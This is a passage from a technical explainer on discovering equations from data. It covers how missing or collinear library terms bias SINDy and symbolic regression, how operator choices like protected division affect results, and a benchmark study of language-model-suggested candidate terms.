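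Plotting the residual reveals more than adding it up, because a missing term leaves a pattern while random noise scatters evenly around zero. The residual of the cubic fit follows a smooth curve that crosses zero five times between −1 and 1. With 1% noise, no single measurement would reveal the curve, but averaging 400 measurements taken at nearly the same angle would reduce the noise to about 0.00025, a quarter of the error at the ends of the range. More data can expose the omission, although it cannot correct the coefficients. The user has to check whether the residual correlates with functions that the final equation does not include, because least squares has already removed any correlation with the terms it does include.

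Testing the model on new data can reveal that a term is missing only if the data extend beyond the training range. A random fifth of the measurements, held back from training, would cover the same range of angles, where the model imitates the missing term just as well. Holding back the largest swings is a much harder test. The cubic model trained on angles up to 1 radian has an error of 0.03 at 1.5 radians, about 30 times its largest error in training, and 0.17 at 2 radians.

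For chaotic systems, such a test should compare rates of change rather than long simulations, because chaos magnifies tiny differences. de Silva and colleagues recovered the Lorenz equations with the right terms and nearly exact coefficients, yet the simulated path drifted away from the true one. A failure outside the training range can also come from noise in the coefficients or a real change in the physics.

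Refitting the model on different ranges of data helps to tell these causes apart. If the library contains the sine, its coefficient stays the same for small and large swings, apart from noise. The coefficients of a substitute shift systematically, as they do when θ and θ³ stand in for the sine:

| Range of angles (radians) | Coefficient of θ | Coefficient of θ³ | Largest error within the range | Prediction at θ = 3 (true value 0.14) |
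|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.998 | −0.158 | 0.001 | −1.26 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.972 | −0.133 | 0.028 | −0.67 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.878 | −0.099 | 0.168 | −0.03 |

Sometimes the terms themselves change. Brunton and colleagues applied SINDy to a simulated flow past a cylinder, reduced to three variables: x and y for the regular shedding of vortices, and z for a slower shift in the average flow. When the data included the period before the flow settled into regular shedding, SINDy returned quadratic terms such as xz, which agree with the equations of fluid motion. Without that period, it returned cubic terms in x and y. The library contained the right terms, but z is close to x² + y² in the settled flow, so xz and x(x² + y²) are nearly the same on that data.

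A library can also lack a whole variable. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz simulated predator and prey populations in which an outside influence u, which varied over time, added u² to the growth of the prey. They trained SINDy on the first 100 time units and tested it on the next 100. Without access to u, SINDy produced an unstable model. Once they added functions of u to the library, it recovered the correct terms and coefficients almost exactly. The instability was a sign that something was wrong, but no test on the populations alone would have identified the missing influence.

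### Fitting what a known model leaves over

Scientists often know most of an equation and suspect that a small part is missing. Discrepancy modeling keeps the known part fixed and uses the data only to learn the rest. Ebers, Steele and Kutz (2023), in *Discrepancy Modeling Framework*, write the true dynamics as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)

where f is the known model and g is the missing physics. They describe two ways to learn the correction.

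In the first approach, the program evaluates f at each measurement and subtracts it from the measured rate of change. The remainder is g plus noise, which SINDy or another method can fit. In the second, the program simulates the known model, subtracts the simulated path from the measured one and fits the difference. Ebers and colleagues recommend the first approach when the equation itself is incomplete, and the second when the equation is right but measurements still differ from its predictions, for example because of a systematic sensor error. Leaving out a small force makes the simulated path drift further from the measured one over time, so the gap between them depends on the system's history as well as its current state, which makes it hard to infer the force from the gap. But the first approach needs good estimates of the rates of change, so it suits low or moderate noise.

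For the pendulum, the user could subtract −9.81 sin θ from the measured acceleration and fit the remainder. If friction is the only missing effect, regression with a library containing ω would recover −0.05ω. Because the sine term has already been subtracted, the regression cannot substitute polynomial terms for it.

If SINDy fits the remainder, however, it still needs a library, and the bias formula applies to that library too. Suppose the friction is air drag that grows with the square of the speed, so it is proportional to ω|ω|, and the library contains only ω and ω³. For speeds spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best fit to ω|ω| is about 0.31ω + 0.73ω³, with a largest error of 0.04. A reader would infer a friction term proportional to speed, which does not exist. At a speed of 3, the fitted drag is 20.6 instead of 9.

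The known model can also absorb part of the discrepancy if the user first tunes its constants on the same data. Suppose the law is again y = θ − θ³/6 and the known model is a multiple of θ. The theoretical coefficient is 1, and subtracting θ leaves exactly −θ³/6. If the user fits the coefficient first, it comes out as 0.9, as before, and the remainder is 0.1θ − θ³/6. Fitting that remainder with θ³ alone gives a coefficient of −0.027, less than a fifth of the true value. Fitting both terms together would avoid the error, and so would taking the coefficient of θ from theory or a separate experiment.

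Ebers and colleagues also fit the discrepancy with neural networks and with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that interpolates between measurements and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. These methods need no list of candidate terms, but they don't produce a readable equation for g, and the correction may not hold where there were no data.

### When a local approximation is enough

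Many useful formulas are local approximations. Engineers routinely replace sin θ with θ for small swings. At 1 radian, that approximation is off by 0.16, while the cubic fit is off by only 0.001. The cubic can predict the motion of a clock pendulum with no measurable loss of accuracy. The same is true for any application that needs only predictions within the range of the training data.

The equation does not include that range, so the user has to keep track of it separately. A simulation of the model may also leave the range on its own. An unstable model will do this, and so will the cubic pendulum once a simulated push carries it past 144°.

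A local approximation is a weaker basis for measuring a physical constant. For a pendulum one meter long, the coefficient of sin θ equals the strength of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. A user who took the coefficient of θ in the cubic model for this constant would get 9.79 from swings up to 1 radian, which is good enough for many purposes. The estimate would get worse with a wider range of data, falling to 9.53 for swings up to 2 radians and 8.61 for swings up to 3 radians.

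Brunton and colleagues use the history of astronomy to show what a local description leaves out. Kepler's ellipses described the planets' motion accurately but did not explain how a planet would respond to a disturbance. Newton's laws explained this, and engineers could use them to land a spacecraft on the Moon. By this standard, a polynomial that matches the pendulum's usual swings is more like Kepler's ellipses than Newton's laws.

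The approximation can still be a clue to the true law. Someone who sees coefficients near 1, −1/6 and 1/120 may recognize the sine and add it to the library. The first two coefficients are not enough, because the power series of x/(1 + x²/6) also begins with x − x³/6. This function stays within 0.016 of sin x between −1 and 1, but at x = 3 it equals 1.2, while the sine is 0.14. To tell them apart from small values of x, the data must be good enough to determine the coefficient of x⁵, which is 0.028 for the fraction and 0.008 for the sine.

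## Why a larger library does not remove the problem

Including every plausible term in the library can prevent the bias that a missing term causes in the other coefficients. When Brunton and colleagues gave SINDy polynomials, sines and cosines together, it selected the one correct sine, but their simulated system had only one variable. With more variables, the library grows quickly, and some of its terms may have such similar values on the available data that the regression cannot determine which of them belongs to the law.

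### How quickly the choices multiply

A library of all products of n variables up to degree d, including the constant, has C(n + d, d) terms, which is the number of ways to choose d items from n + d.

| Variables | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 56 |
| 5 | 21 | 56 | 252 |
| 10 | 66 | 286 | 3,003 |

Each variable has its own equation, so ten variables at degree 5 give 3,003 candidate terms per equation and 30,030 coefficients in total. With fewer than 3,003 measurements, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. The number of possible short equations grows faster than the library. There are 27,720 ways to choose three terms from a library of 56, and about 4.5 billion ways to choose three from a library of 3,003.

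Quade, Abel and colleagues (2018) warned in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Rapid Model Recovery* that SINDy may fail if the library functions overlap too much, and that each additional term to identify requires more data to separate its effect from the others. They also noted that the computation needed for least squares grows with the cube of the number of terms. By that rule, 3,003 terms need about 150,000 times as much computation as 56.

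For genetic programming, the relevant count is the number of trees. If every operator takes two inputs, a tree with m operator nodes has m + 1 leaves. The number of possible shapes is the Catalan number, which is 1, 2, 5 and 14 for m = 1 to 4. With b operators and L leaf symbols to choose from, the number of trees is

Catalan(m) × bᵐ × Lᵐ⁺¹

Four operators and three leaf symbols give 870,912 trees with four operator nodes. Doubling the number of operators multiplies this by 2⁴ = 16, to about 13.9 million. With ten operator nodes, the same change multiplies the count by 1,024.

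Many of these trees write the same function in different ways. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) replaced the random search with a list of every expression up to a fixed size. From eight primitives they built 5.2 million valid trees with up to ten nodes, but found only 134,234 different functions among them. Generating the ten-node expressions and removing the duplicates took 46 minutes on 196 processor cores. The time for c nodes and k primitives grew roughly as (1.5k)ᶜ, so the same job with twice as many primitives would take about 33 days.

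Extra operators can therefore put a formula out of reach. In *Optimal inflationary potentials*, Sousa, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) applied the method to inflation, the rapid expansion that most cosmologists think took place in the very early universe. They searched for formulas for the potential, the energy that drove this expansion. With 13 primitives, they could list expressions only up to eight nodes, but the Starobinsky potential, a leading candidate, requires nine. With ten primitives, they could search far enough to include it, and it ranked 1,272nd.

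### When the data cannot separate two terms

A longer library also makes collinearity more likely, which means that some terms are nearly weighted sums of others on the data at hand. The pendulum shows how this happens. For small swings, sin θ and θ are almost equal. Ignoring friction, suppose the true acceleration is −9.81 sin θ, the library contains both sin θ and θ, and the angles stay within 0.1 radians (about 6°). The formula

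10 sin θ − 19.81θ

then differs from the truth by at most 0.0033, about a third of a percent of the largest acceleration. Noise of 1% would easily hide the difference. Yet the coefficient of the sine has the wrong sign, and at 90° the formula gives −21.1 instead of −9.81.

The condition number measures how severe the collinearity is. Scale every library column to the same length, then consider all sets of coefficients whose squares add up to 1. Some sets produce a large combined signal, while in others the columns nearly cancel. The condition number is the size of the largest signal divided by the size of the smallest. For two columns with an overlap of r, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that they are proportional, it equals

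√((1 + r)/(1 − r))

This is 1 when r = 0, and about 45 when r = 0.999.

The table shows how the range of swing angles affects a regression that uses both θ and sin θ. It assumes 1,000 measurements, angles spread evenly over the range, and 1% noise in the acceleration. The standard error is the typical error in the estimated sine coefficient, whose true value is −9.81.

| Largest angle (radians) | Condition number | Standard error of the sine coefficient |
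|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,600 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 44 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.0055 |

If the library contained only the sine, the standard error would be 0.0031 in all three cases. For the smallest swings, adding one unnecessary term makes that error more than 2,000 times larger. SINDy's threshold is little help here, because the noise usually gives both terms large coefficients.

Bao and Kutz (2025), in *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery*, describe the same effect with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how tightly the data constrain each combination of coefficients. For SINDy with evenly distributed random noise of variance σ², the matrix is

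ΘᵀΘ/σ²

Each eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix measures how much information the data contain about one combination of coefficients. The variance of any unbiased estimate of that combination is at least 1 divided by the eigenvalue, so when the eigenvalue is near zero, the data barely constrain the combination. In the pendulum example, this combination is the difference between the coefficients of θ and sin θ.

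When the data barely distinguish a true term from a false one, noise can give the false term the larger coefficient, and the threshold may then delete the true term and keep the false one. Bao and Kutz estimate that this risk rises in proportion to the noise and to the condition number of the Fisher matrix, which is the square of the library's condition number. The estimate can be only a rough guide, since a probability cannot exceed 1. They give x² and xy as an example of terms that may be hard to separate. When y stays close to x, the columns for these terms are nearly identical.

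Collecting more measurements of the same kind reduces the error slowly. The user would need about five million measurements, instead of 1,000, to reduce the standard error for the smallest swings from 7.1 to 0.1. With swings of up to 1 radian, 1,000 measurements would give a standard error below 0.1.

### False terms in place of true ones

In *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026) studied how collinearity affects the equations SINDy returns for biological systems. They simulated a population model with one prey species (x₁) and two predators (x₂ and x₃), and a chemical reaction network with four substances. The data had no measurement noise, and the libraries contained every term in the true equations. The population model's library had all 20 polynomial terms up to the third degree, and the chemical network's had all 15 up to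 the second degree.

SINDy returned the wrong terms in all seven equations. These are the results for the three populations:

| Rate of change of | True equation | SINDy's equation |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2x₁ − 0.118x₁² − 0.1x₁x₂ − 0.2x₁x₃ | 0.119x₁³ − 0.273x₁²x₃ |
| x₂ | −0.1x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂ | −0.023x₃ + 0.031x₁x₃ + 0.015x₁²x₃ − 0.02x₁x₂x₃ |
| x₃ | −0.1x₃ + 0.4x₁x₃ | −0.098x₃ + 6.136x₁² − 2.02x₁³ − 1.441x₁²x₃ + 0.109x₁x₃² |

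SINDy's equation for the prey contains none of the four true terms. It is also shorter than the true equation, so a user who preferred simple models would have had no reason to distrust it. In the third equation, SINDy found the predator's death rate almost exactly but replaced the term for feeding on prey, x₁x₃, with four others. One of these, 6.136x₁², would make the predator population grow even when there were no predators.

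To find out why, Feng and colleagues calculated the condition number of the columns for only the missing and false terms in each equation. It ranged from about 3,000 to 800,000 for the population model, and was around a million for the full library. The false terms were strongly correlated with the true ones they replaced. Noise-free data do not prevent this substitution, because a program still makes small errors when it estimates rates of change from measurements. With a condition number of a million, an error of one part in a million can produce errors in the coefficients as large as the coefficients themselves.

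For three of the four chemical equations, the condition number was between 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁸. A likely reason is that the rates of change of x₂ and x₃ are exact opposites, so their sum stays constant throughout a run. If that constant is C, then x₁x₂ = Cx₁ − x₁x₃, and regression on data from that run alone could not distinguish the true term from its replacement. In exact arithmetic the condition number would be infinite, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so the computed value is a very large number instead.

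In the fourth chemical equation, SINDy kept the only true term, 1.51x₃, but estimated its coefficient as 0.106 and added six false terms. Standard SINDy also returned equations with too many terms in Basiri and Nicholson's benchmark.

Feng and colleagues then examined nine published models of biological systems with 4 to 15 variables, using data interpolated from experiments. Condition numbers generally rose as the degree of the library increased from 2 to 5, but they did not rise steadily with the number of variables. Systems with both very fast and very slow reactions were especially prone to collinearity, because they quickly settle into a small part of their possible states.

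Even a short library can have this problem. In *From Video-to-PDE*, Acosta-Minoli and Sarkar (2026) looked for an equation describing how ink spreads through a dish of water, using video they had filmed from above. Their largest library had only eight terms, two of them for the ink's overall drift, but its condition number was about 100,000. Three of the smaller libraries had condition numbers of 20 or less. They therefore restricted the search to small libraries and chose among the resulting equations by simulating later parts of the video. Since nobody knows the true equation for the brightness of the ink in a video, this test can show only which equation predicts best.

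Chaotic systems visit more states, but they too eventually stay within a limited set. In *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*, Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fitted 70 chaotic systems with polynomials up to the fourth degree, a library that contained every true term. They warn that a model's coefficients can be wrong even when its error in the rates of change is extremely small, but add that such a model is often more than adequate for forecasting. Performance did not depend significantly on how chaotic or nonlinear the system was, so a library with many unnecessary terms does not always lead to failure.

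### Better data and narrower libraries

Feng and colleagues first tried to fix the collinearity by building the library from orthogonal polynomials, which combine powers of x so that the columns do not overlap. For example, x² overlaps with the constant 1, but (3x² − 1)/2 does not if x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. On the original data this helped little and sometimes made matters worse, because the states of biological systems are rarely distributed in the way these polynomials require.

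Feng and colleagues then ran many short simulations from widely spread initial states. They selected measurements to match the distribution that each set of polynomials requires. Using these data, SINDy recovered every equation in both systems, even with polynomials up to the fifth degree, which gave 56 terms for the populations and 126 for the chemicals. Different starting states also make x₂ + x₃ differ between chemical runs, which breaks the exact relation between the true and false terms. A larger library is therefore much less harmful when the data cover more of the system's possible states, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data is often impractical in large biological experiments.

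Prior knowledge can shorten the library instead. *Discovering PDEs equivariant under rigid motions* (Ballerin and Grong, 2026) considers laws that stay the same when one shifts, rotates or reflects the space. This symmetry rules out many candidates. For instance, a law for spreading heat cannot treat the horizontal direction differently from the vertical one, so the second derivatives in the two directions must appear as a sum. With at most three factors and four derivatives per term, only 20 independent terms remain, whether the space has two dimensions or ten.

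On simulated data from five equations with this symmetry, the restricted libraries recovered the correct form more often than standard ones, and their advantage was greatest when the noise was uneven across space. However, Ballerin and Grong found that the condition number was not the main factor in whether recovery succeeded. Feng and colleagues say that no particular value guarantees success or failure. A high condition number suggests that the data may not distinguish the terms, but the recovered equation can still be wrong when the number is low.

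### How the operator set changes the ranking

The operator set can affect which formula symbolic regression selects, because it determines how long each formula is. But an unused operator does not inflate the errors in the other coefficients, because symbolic regression does not estimate a coefficient for every primitive at once.

To weigh accuracy against length, Bartlett and colleagues use the minimum description length principle. It favors the formula that allows one to transmit the data in the shortest message, counting both the formula and the errors that it leaves. They calculate the length as

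−ln ℒ + k ln n + Σ ln cⱼ − (p/2) ln 3 + Σ(½ ln Iᵢᵢ + ln|aᵢ|)

The first term measures the misfit, where ℒ is the probability of the data under the formula with its best-fitting constants. The second penalizes the formula's structure. A tree with k nodes contains k symbols, and specifying each one from a set of n takes ln n units of information. The remaining terms penalize the formula's numbers. The cⱼ are whole numbers that arise when the program simplifies a formula, the aᵢ are the p fitted constants, and Iᵢᵢ is the Fisher information about aᵢ.

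Here n is the number of different symbols in the formula, including variables, not the number available to the search. All fitted constants together count as one symbol. For example, a × x × x has five nodes and three different symbols (a, x and ×), so its structural charge is 5 ln 3 = 5.49. Adding sine to the operator set would not change this charge, but adding a square operator could, because it would allow a different tree for the same function.

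Sousa and colleagues scored potentials with two sets. Both contained the variable φ, fitted constants, the four arithmetic operations, the reciprocal, exp and log. Set A added sine, square root, square and cube, while Set B added only a general power. For the potential aφ⁴, the scores were:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | a × square(square(φ)) | a × φ × φ × φ × φ |
| Nodes, k | 5 | 9 |
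| Different symbols, n | 4 | 3 |
| Structure, k ln n | 6.93 | 9.89 |
| Misfit | 168.23 | 168.23 |
| Constants | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Total | 175.85 | 178.81 |

The function and the data are the same, but the total differs by 2.96. Bartlett and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions of several formulas, each weighted by exp(−L), where L is its description length. That rule would give the potential about 19 times less weight under Set B. The difference has no practical effect here, because the potential fits the data so badly that it ranks far down both lists.

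When formulas have similar scores, a small change in how one is written can alter their order. Bartlett and colleagues ranked formulas for the expansion rate of the universe using two datasets. The standard cosmological model, a + bx³, came 39th and 37th when the program wrote the cube as x × x × x, and 38th and 34th when it wrote the cube as a power. The effect can be much larger for other functions. Sousa and colleagues note that tanh φ has two nodes if tanh is an operator, but 13 if the program must build it from exponentials and arithmetic.

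They therefore advise repeating the analysis with several operator sets and comparing the best formulas at each length. In their own study, the same potential came first with both sets:

exp(−exp(exp(exp φ)))

Set A and Set B produced the same winning equation, and no physicist had proposed anything like it. Both sets contained exp, so their agreement does not show that the equation would still win without that operator. The winner also depended on the scoring rule. When Sousa and colleagues replaced the structural penalty with one that favored patterns from published potentials, the two sets produced different winners.

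### The case for larger function sets

Some evidence favors adding more functions. Kowaliw and Doursat (2016), in *Bias-variance decomposition in Genetic Programming*, concluded that larger and more diverse function sets are always preferable, because evolution easily eliminates harmful functions. They used linear genetic programming, which evolves a list of instructions instead of a tree, and tested it on two regression problems (a hat-shaped surface and the distance between two points in one to five dimensions) and two classification problems (interlocking spirals and handwritten digits).

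They compared a short list of functions, chosen for each problem, with a long list of 18. The long list gave an equal or lower average error on every problem. For the distance problems, they also counted how many of 50 runs found the exact formula:

| Dimensions | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 43 |
| 4 | 0 | 44 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |

In further experiments on the source of the gain, Kowaliw and Doursat used sets of 11 functions, each containing the four arithmetic operations and seven others drawn at random. Most of the additional functions increased the error. In the three-dimensional distance problem, 10 of 13 did, but a function called mag2 reduced the average error from 9.556 to 0.414.

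The function mag2 calculates √(a² + b²), the repeated building block of the distance formula. The short list could already represent this formula with subtraction, squares, addition and a square root. Adding mag2 made the formula much easier to find, because it cut the three-dimensional version from nine operations to five.

Unlike SINDy, genetic programming does not fit all its functions at once, so these results conflict less with the evidence on collinearity than their conclusion suggests. Kowaliw and Doursat also scored most of their experiments by prediction error, and a wrong formula can still predict well. Their three best solutions for the hat-shaped surface had very small errors and, like the true formula, all depended on a² + b², but they otherwise differed widely from one another and from the true formula.

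The exact recoveries on the distance problems are stronger evidence, since the larger set did help the program find the right formula there. But that set happened to contain mag2, a function that closely suited the target, and most of its other functions worsened results on average. A scientist searching for an unknown law cannot know whether any of the functions they add will suit it as closely. Even 18 functions are few compared with the thousands of terms that a polynomial library can hold, and Kowaliw and Doursat allowed up to ten million evaluations per run on the harder distance problems.

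## Experiments that change only the operators or candidate terms

*Towards Automatic Grammatical Evolution for Real-world Symbolic Regression* (2021) notes that no systematic method exists for choosing a function set and that domain experts still largely make the choice. The most direct evidence on which functions to include comes from experiments that change only the primitives and keep the data, search and scoring the same.

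### Protected operators and the analytic quotient

Nearly every operator set includes division, and the way a program handles division by zero affects how well its formulas work on new data. Koza's protected division follows the rule

f ÷ g = f/g if g ≠ 0, and 1 if g = 0

where f and g are the values of the two branches below the division node. A tiny but nonzero divisor still gives a huge result.

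Suppose a formula contains the term 0.001/(x − 0.55), and the training data are 21 points between −1 and 1, spaced 0.1 apart. At the nearest points, 0.5 and 0.6, the term equals −0.02 and 0.02, so it barely affects the error. At x = 0.5501 it equals 10. Selection cannot remove this spike because no training point falls on it. Protected exponentiation, which raises |f| to the power g, can also produce very large values. For example, a base of 0.001 with an exponent of −2 gives a million.

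The analytic quotient replaces division with

AQ(f, g) = f/√(1 + g²)

The square root is at least 1, so the quotient is never larger in magnitude than f. In the example, the term would stay below 0.001 everywhere. When g is large, the quotient is close to f/|g|. *d(Tree)-by-dx* (Rockett, Kaszubowski Lopes and colleagues, 2019) points out another advantage. The quotient has derivatives of every order at every point, so a program can differentiate any tree built from it and +, − and ×. Fast optimization methods, such as those used to control heating in buildings, need these derivatives.

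Across 43 symbolic regression problems, Koza's protected division and exponentiation made formulas less accurate on new data, both in ordinary tree-based genetic programming and in grammatical evolution, which uses the rules of a formal grammar to turn strings of numbers into formulas. Choosing the final formula with a separate validation set of moderate size did not eliminate this loss of accuracy. The analytic quotient and the sine performed about equally well on average, and using them together improved both the fit to the training data and the accuracy on new data. The test sets were very large, which matters because a small one could miss narrow spikes just as the training data do.

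In *Enhancement of Model Generalisation in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*, Ni (2013) compared the analytic quotient with protected and ordinary division. The quotient gave systematically lower errors, which Ni attributes mainly to the absence of jumps and infinite values.

Results from Nicolau, Agapitos and colleagues (2015), in *Guidelines for defining benchmark problems in Genetic Programming*, suggest how large the spikes can be. They ran genetic programming 100 times on a smooth function that never exceeds 0.84, using 50 training points and 50,000 test points. The median squared error was 0.023, worse than the 0.013 from predicting the average. In at least a quarter of the runs, the error was 19.7 or more. A single prediction of about 1,000 among the 50,000 would cause an error that large. The operators included protected division and the exponential, but the experiment did not vary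 them, so it cannot show which of the two caused the large errors.

Protected operators also differ between programs. Nicolau and colleagues used a logarithm that returns its input unchanged when the input is zero or negative, so ln(−5) is −5. Other programs return 0. Two studies that list the same operators can therefore search different sets of functions.

The analytic quotient also has drawbacks that comparing prediction errors does not reveal. It ignores the sign of the divisor, so AQ(1, 2) and AQ(1, −2) are both 0.447. A program that has only +, −, × and the analytic quotient also cannot write Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/r², because every formula it can build is finite at r = 0, while 1/r² grows without limit as r approaches 0. Such a formula cannot match 1/r² exactly even over a short range of distances, because both are analytic for r > 0, and analytic functions that agree on an interval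 must agree over that whole range.

The program can still approximate the law closely. With kq₁q₂ set to 1, AQ(100, 100r²) differs from 1/r² by only 0.005% at r = 1. At r = 0.1 it gives 70.7 instead of 100, and at r = 0 it gives 100. This approximation would work very well for prediction over moderate distances, but it describes a force that levels off when the charges meet. Users who want safe predictions therefore have good reason to replace division, but they may need to keep it if they are looking for an exact law.

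The choice of operators can also affect how easy the search is. *Guiding function set selection in genetic programming based on fitness landscape analysis* (2013) compared function sets on many regression problems using autocorrelation, which measures how similar the errors of neighboring formulas are. A set's autocorrelation was strongly related to its performance, so the paper proposes using it to choose a set. But autocorrelation can't guarantee that a set is sufficient, because a set that is easy to search might still lack an operator the equation needs, such as sine.

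### One search with three sources of candidates

In *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*, Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed only the candidate terms of a regression to find out whether a language model could add useful terms to a fixed library.

Yao and colleagues used LSR-Synth, a benchmark of invented equations. A language model may have seen a famous law such as Coulomb's in its training data and could recite it instead of discovering it, so LSR-Synth combines established scientific mechanisms with new terms. Their version has 129 tasks: 24 on population growth, 44 on physical oscillations, 36 on chemical reactions and 25 on materials. Each task comes with 4,000 training points, 500 test points from the same range and 500 from outside it.

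They compared three sources of candidates:

- **The fixed library.** A program builds terms mechanically from a published operator set, without using the meaning of the variables. For each variable v, it offers v, v², v³, sin(av), cos(av), exp(av), exp(−av), log(|v| + a), √|v| and |v|ᵃ. It also offers simple products of two variables, such as sin(av) × w. This gives 10 terms for one variable, 30 for two and 60 for three.
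- **The language model.** The model suggests 14 terms, and the program adds up to 20 products of them.
- **The union.** The search can use all the terms from both sources.

The letter a stands for a constant inside a term, and the program fits this constant along with the coefficients. Unlike a standard SINDy library, this one can therefore include sin(1.7θ) without listing 1.7 in advance.

The search itself was the same in each case:

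1. Start with every variable as a linear term.
2. Try adding each remaining candidate in turn, refitting all the constants each time.
3. Keep the candidate that reduces the training error the most.
4. Repeat for up to five rounds, stopping early if the best candidate reduces the error by less than 0.1% or if almost no error remains.

Yao and colleagues ran every task with four random seeds, for a total of 516 runs per source. For each task and seed, all the sources used the same sample of at most 800 training points, the same fitting program and the same stopping rules.

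They also varied the information given to the language model. In the named condition, it received the real variable names and a description of the scientific field. In the anonymous condition, it received only labels such as x₁ and x₂ and the same numerical facts about the data. Finally, they repeated the comparison with a deliberately weak library containing only the first four powers of each variable and a few products.

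They scored the resulting equations in four ways. The 1% score is the share of tasks in which more than 95% of the predictions inside the training range were within 1% of the true value. The 0.1% score is the same, but with a tolerance of 0.1%. The strict score requires an almost perfect fit both inside and outside the training range. Symbolic accuracy measures whether some choice of constants could make the equation identical to the true one. A language model judged this ten times for each equation, and the equation counted as correct only if all ten judgments were yes.

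| Candidate terms | 1% score | 0.1% score | Strict score | Symbolic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fixed library | 77.7% | 62.6% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
| Language model, named | 49.8% | 30.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Language model, anonymous | 41.1% | 22.1% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Full library + named | 77.3% | 62.8% | 39.3% | 18.8% |
| Full library + anonymous | 77.7% | 63.8% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| Polynomial library | 27.5% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
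| Polynomial library + named | 58.1% | 36.2% | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| Polynomial library + anonymous | 49.8% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 5.0% |

Reducing the full library to polynomials cut the 1% score from 77.7% to 27.5%. No other part of the method changed, so the missing terms explain the drop.

Adding the language model's terms to the full library made almost no difference. The changes in the 1% score were smaller than the typical variation between seeds, which was about 1.5 percentage points. With named variables, the language model's terms alone solved 257 of the 516 runs at the 1% level, but the full library on its own solved 254 of those and 147 others. The result was similar in single runs with four language models.

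The same suggestions raised the polynomial library's 1% score from 27.5% to 58.1%. For example, the equation in one population task contains P^(1/3) + P, and no sum of whole-number powers equals a cube root. The language model suggested Pᵃ, and the program fitted a as 1/3. The full library has that term from the start.

Most of this gain did not depend on scientific context. The language model raised the polynomial library's score by 22 percentage points with anonymous variables and by 31 with names and descriptions. The prompt helps explain this, because in both conditions it asked for a diverse set of terms and listed families that the polynomial library lacks, including exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and non-integer powers. Names and descriptions improved the suggestions but did not raise the final score when the full library was in place.

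The 1% score greatly overstates how often the search found the true equation. The full library reached 77.7% on that score but only 19.8% on symbolic accuracy. The polynomial library solved about 36 of the 129 tasks at the 1% level, but only 6 met the strict standard and 2 had the right form. Most of its other successes were probably local approximations, like the cubic that replaced the pendulum's sine.

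Symbolic accuracy is a conservative measure. Of the 4,128 equations that the language model judged, 813 received mixed votes and counted as failures. Under the judging rules, a protected form also does not automatically count as equivalent to the original, so an equation with √|v| in place of √v might fail even though the two agree wherever v is positive.

Adding candidate terms sometimes made the search miss a correct equation. With named variables, there were 26 runs in which the search found the right form with the language model's terms alone but not with the full library. The combined search failed in all 26. This can happen because the search never removes a term, so one that looks promising in an early round can keep it from reaching the combination it would have found with a shorter list.

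### Removing only the terms that an equation needs

The polynomial library lacks several families of functions at once. A narrower test compared the full library with another published set that has no cosine or free power |v|ᵃ. The 1% score fell from 77.7% to 70.0%, and the strict score fell further, from 39.5% to 23.6%. When only a few functions were missing, the remaining terms could often approximate them within the training range but not outside it.

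Yao and colleagues also ran a knockout experiment, in which they removed one family of functions at a time. They chose 15 tasks whose equations depend on exactly one of four families: exponential, trigonometric, logarithmic or fractional powers. For each task, they ran the search with the full library, with the necessary family removed, and with an equal number of unnecessary terms removed. This last version, the sham knockout, controls for the effect of simply having fewer terms. With four seeds per task, each version had 60 runs:

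| Library | Runs that met the 1% standard | Runs that met the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 38 | 12 |
| Necessary family removed | 32 | 1 |
| Same number of unnecessary terms removed | 38 | 13 |

At the 1% level, removing the necessary family lowered the success rate by 10.0 percentage points compared with the sham knockout. The 95% confidence interval, 0.0 to 21.7, includes zero, so Yao and colleagues treat the result as suggestive and call for a larger experiment.

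On the strict score, the difference was 20.0 points, with an interval of 6.7 to 36.7 that excludes zero. The evidence that missing terms cause failure is therefore clearer when the test extends beyond the training range. In an extreme case, removing the exponential family had no effect on the 1% score for the four tasks that needed it but lowered the strict score by 25 points.

This also explains why the 1% result is weak. More than half the runs still met the 1% standard without the necessary family, because other terms could approximate the missing one closely enough. An experiment that measures only the fit within the training range will underestimate the harm from a missing term, however many tasks it includes.

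Fifteen tasks is still a very small sample, and three or four tasks per family are too few to compare the families. These runs also used a lighter search than the main experiment, with 300 training points and fewer starting values for the constants.

### New equations made of familiar parts

A benchmark of invented equations can prevent a language model from reproducing a known answer, but finding the answer may still not require scientific knowledge. The expression P^(1/3) + P may not appear in any textbook on population growth, but any general-purpose library that allows any exponent contains both of its terms.

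Yao and colleagues separate three questions that a single benchmark score combines: whether the whole equation has appeared before, whether the search already has the necessary parts, and whether it can find the right combination within its budget. LSR-Synth was designed around the first question, but a fixed library that ignores what the variables mean can reach many of its target equations.

Published scores on the benchmark are harder to interpret as a result. The best earlier 1% score that Yao and colleagues cite is 63.6%, from a system in which a language model proposes and tests equations. The fixed library scored 77.7%. A high score on LSR-Synth is therefore not enough to show that a language model contributed scientific knowledge. The comparison does not establish that the library is the better method in general, because the two differ in their search methods and computing budgets.

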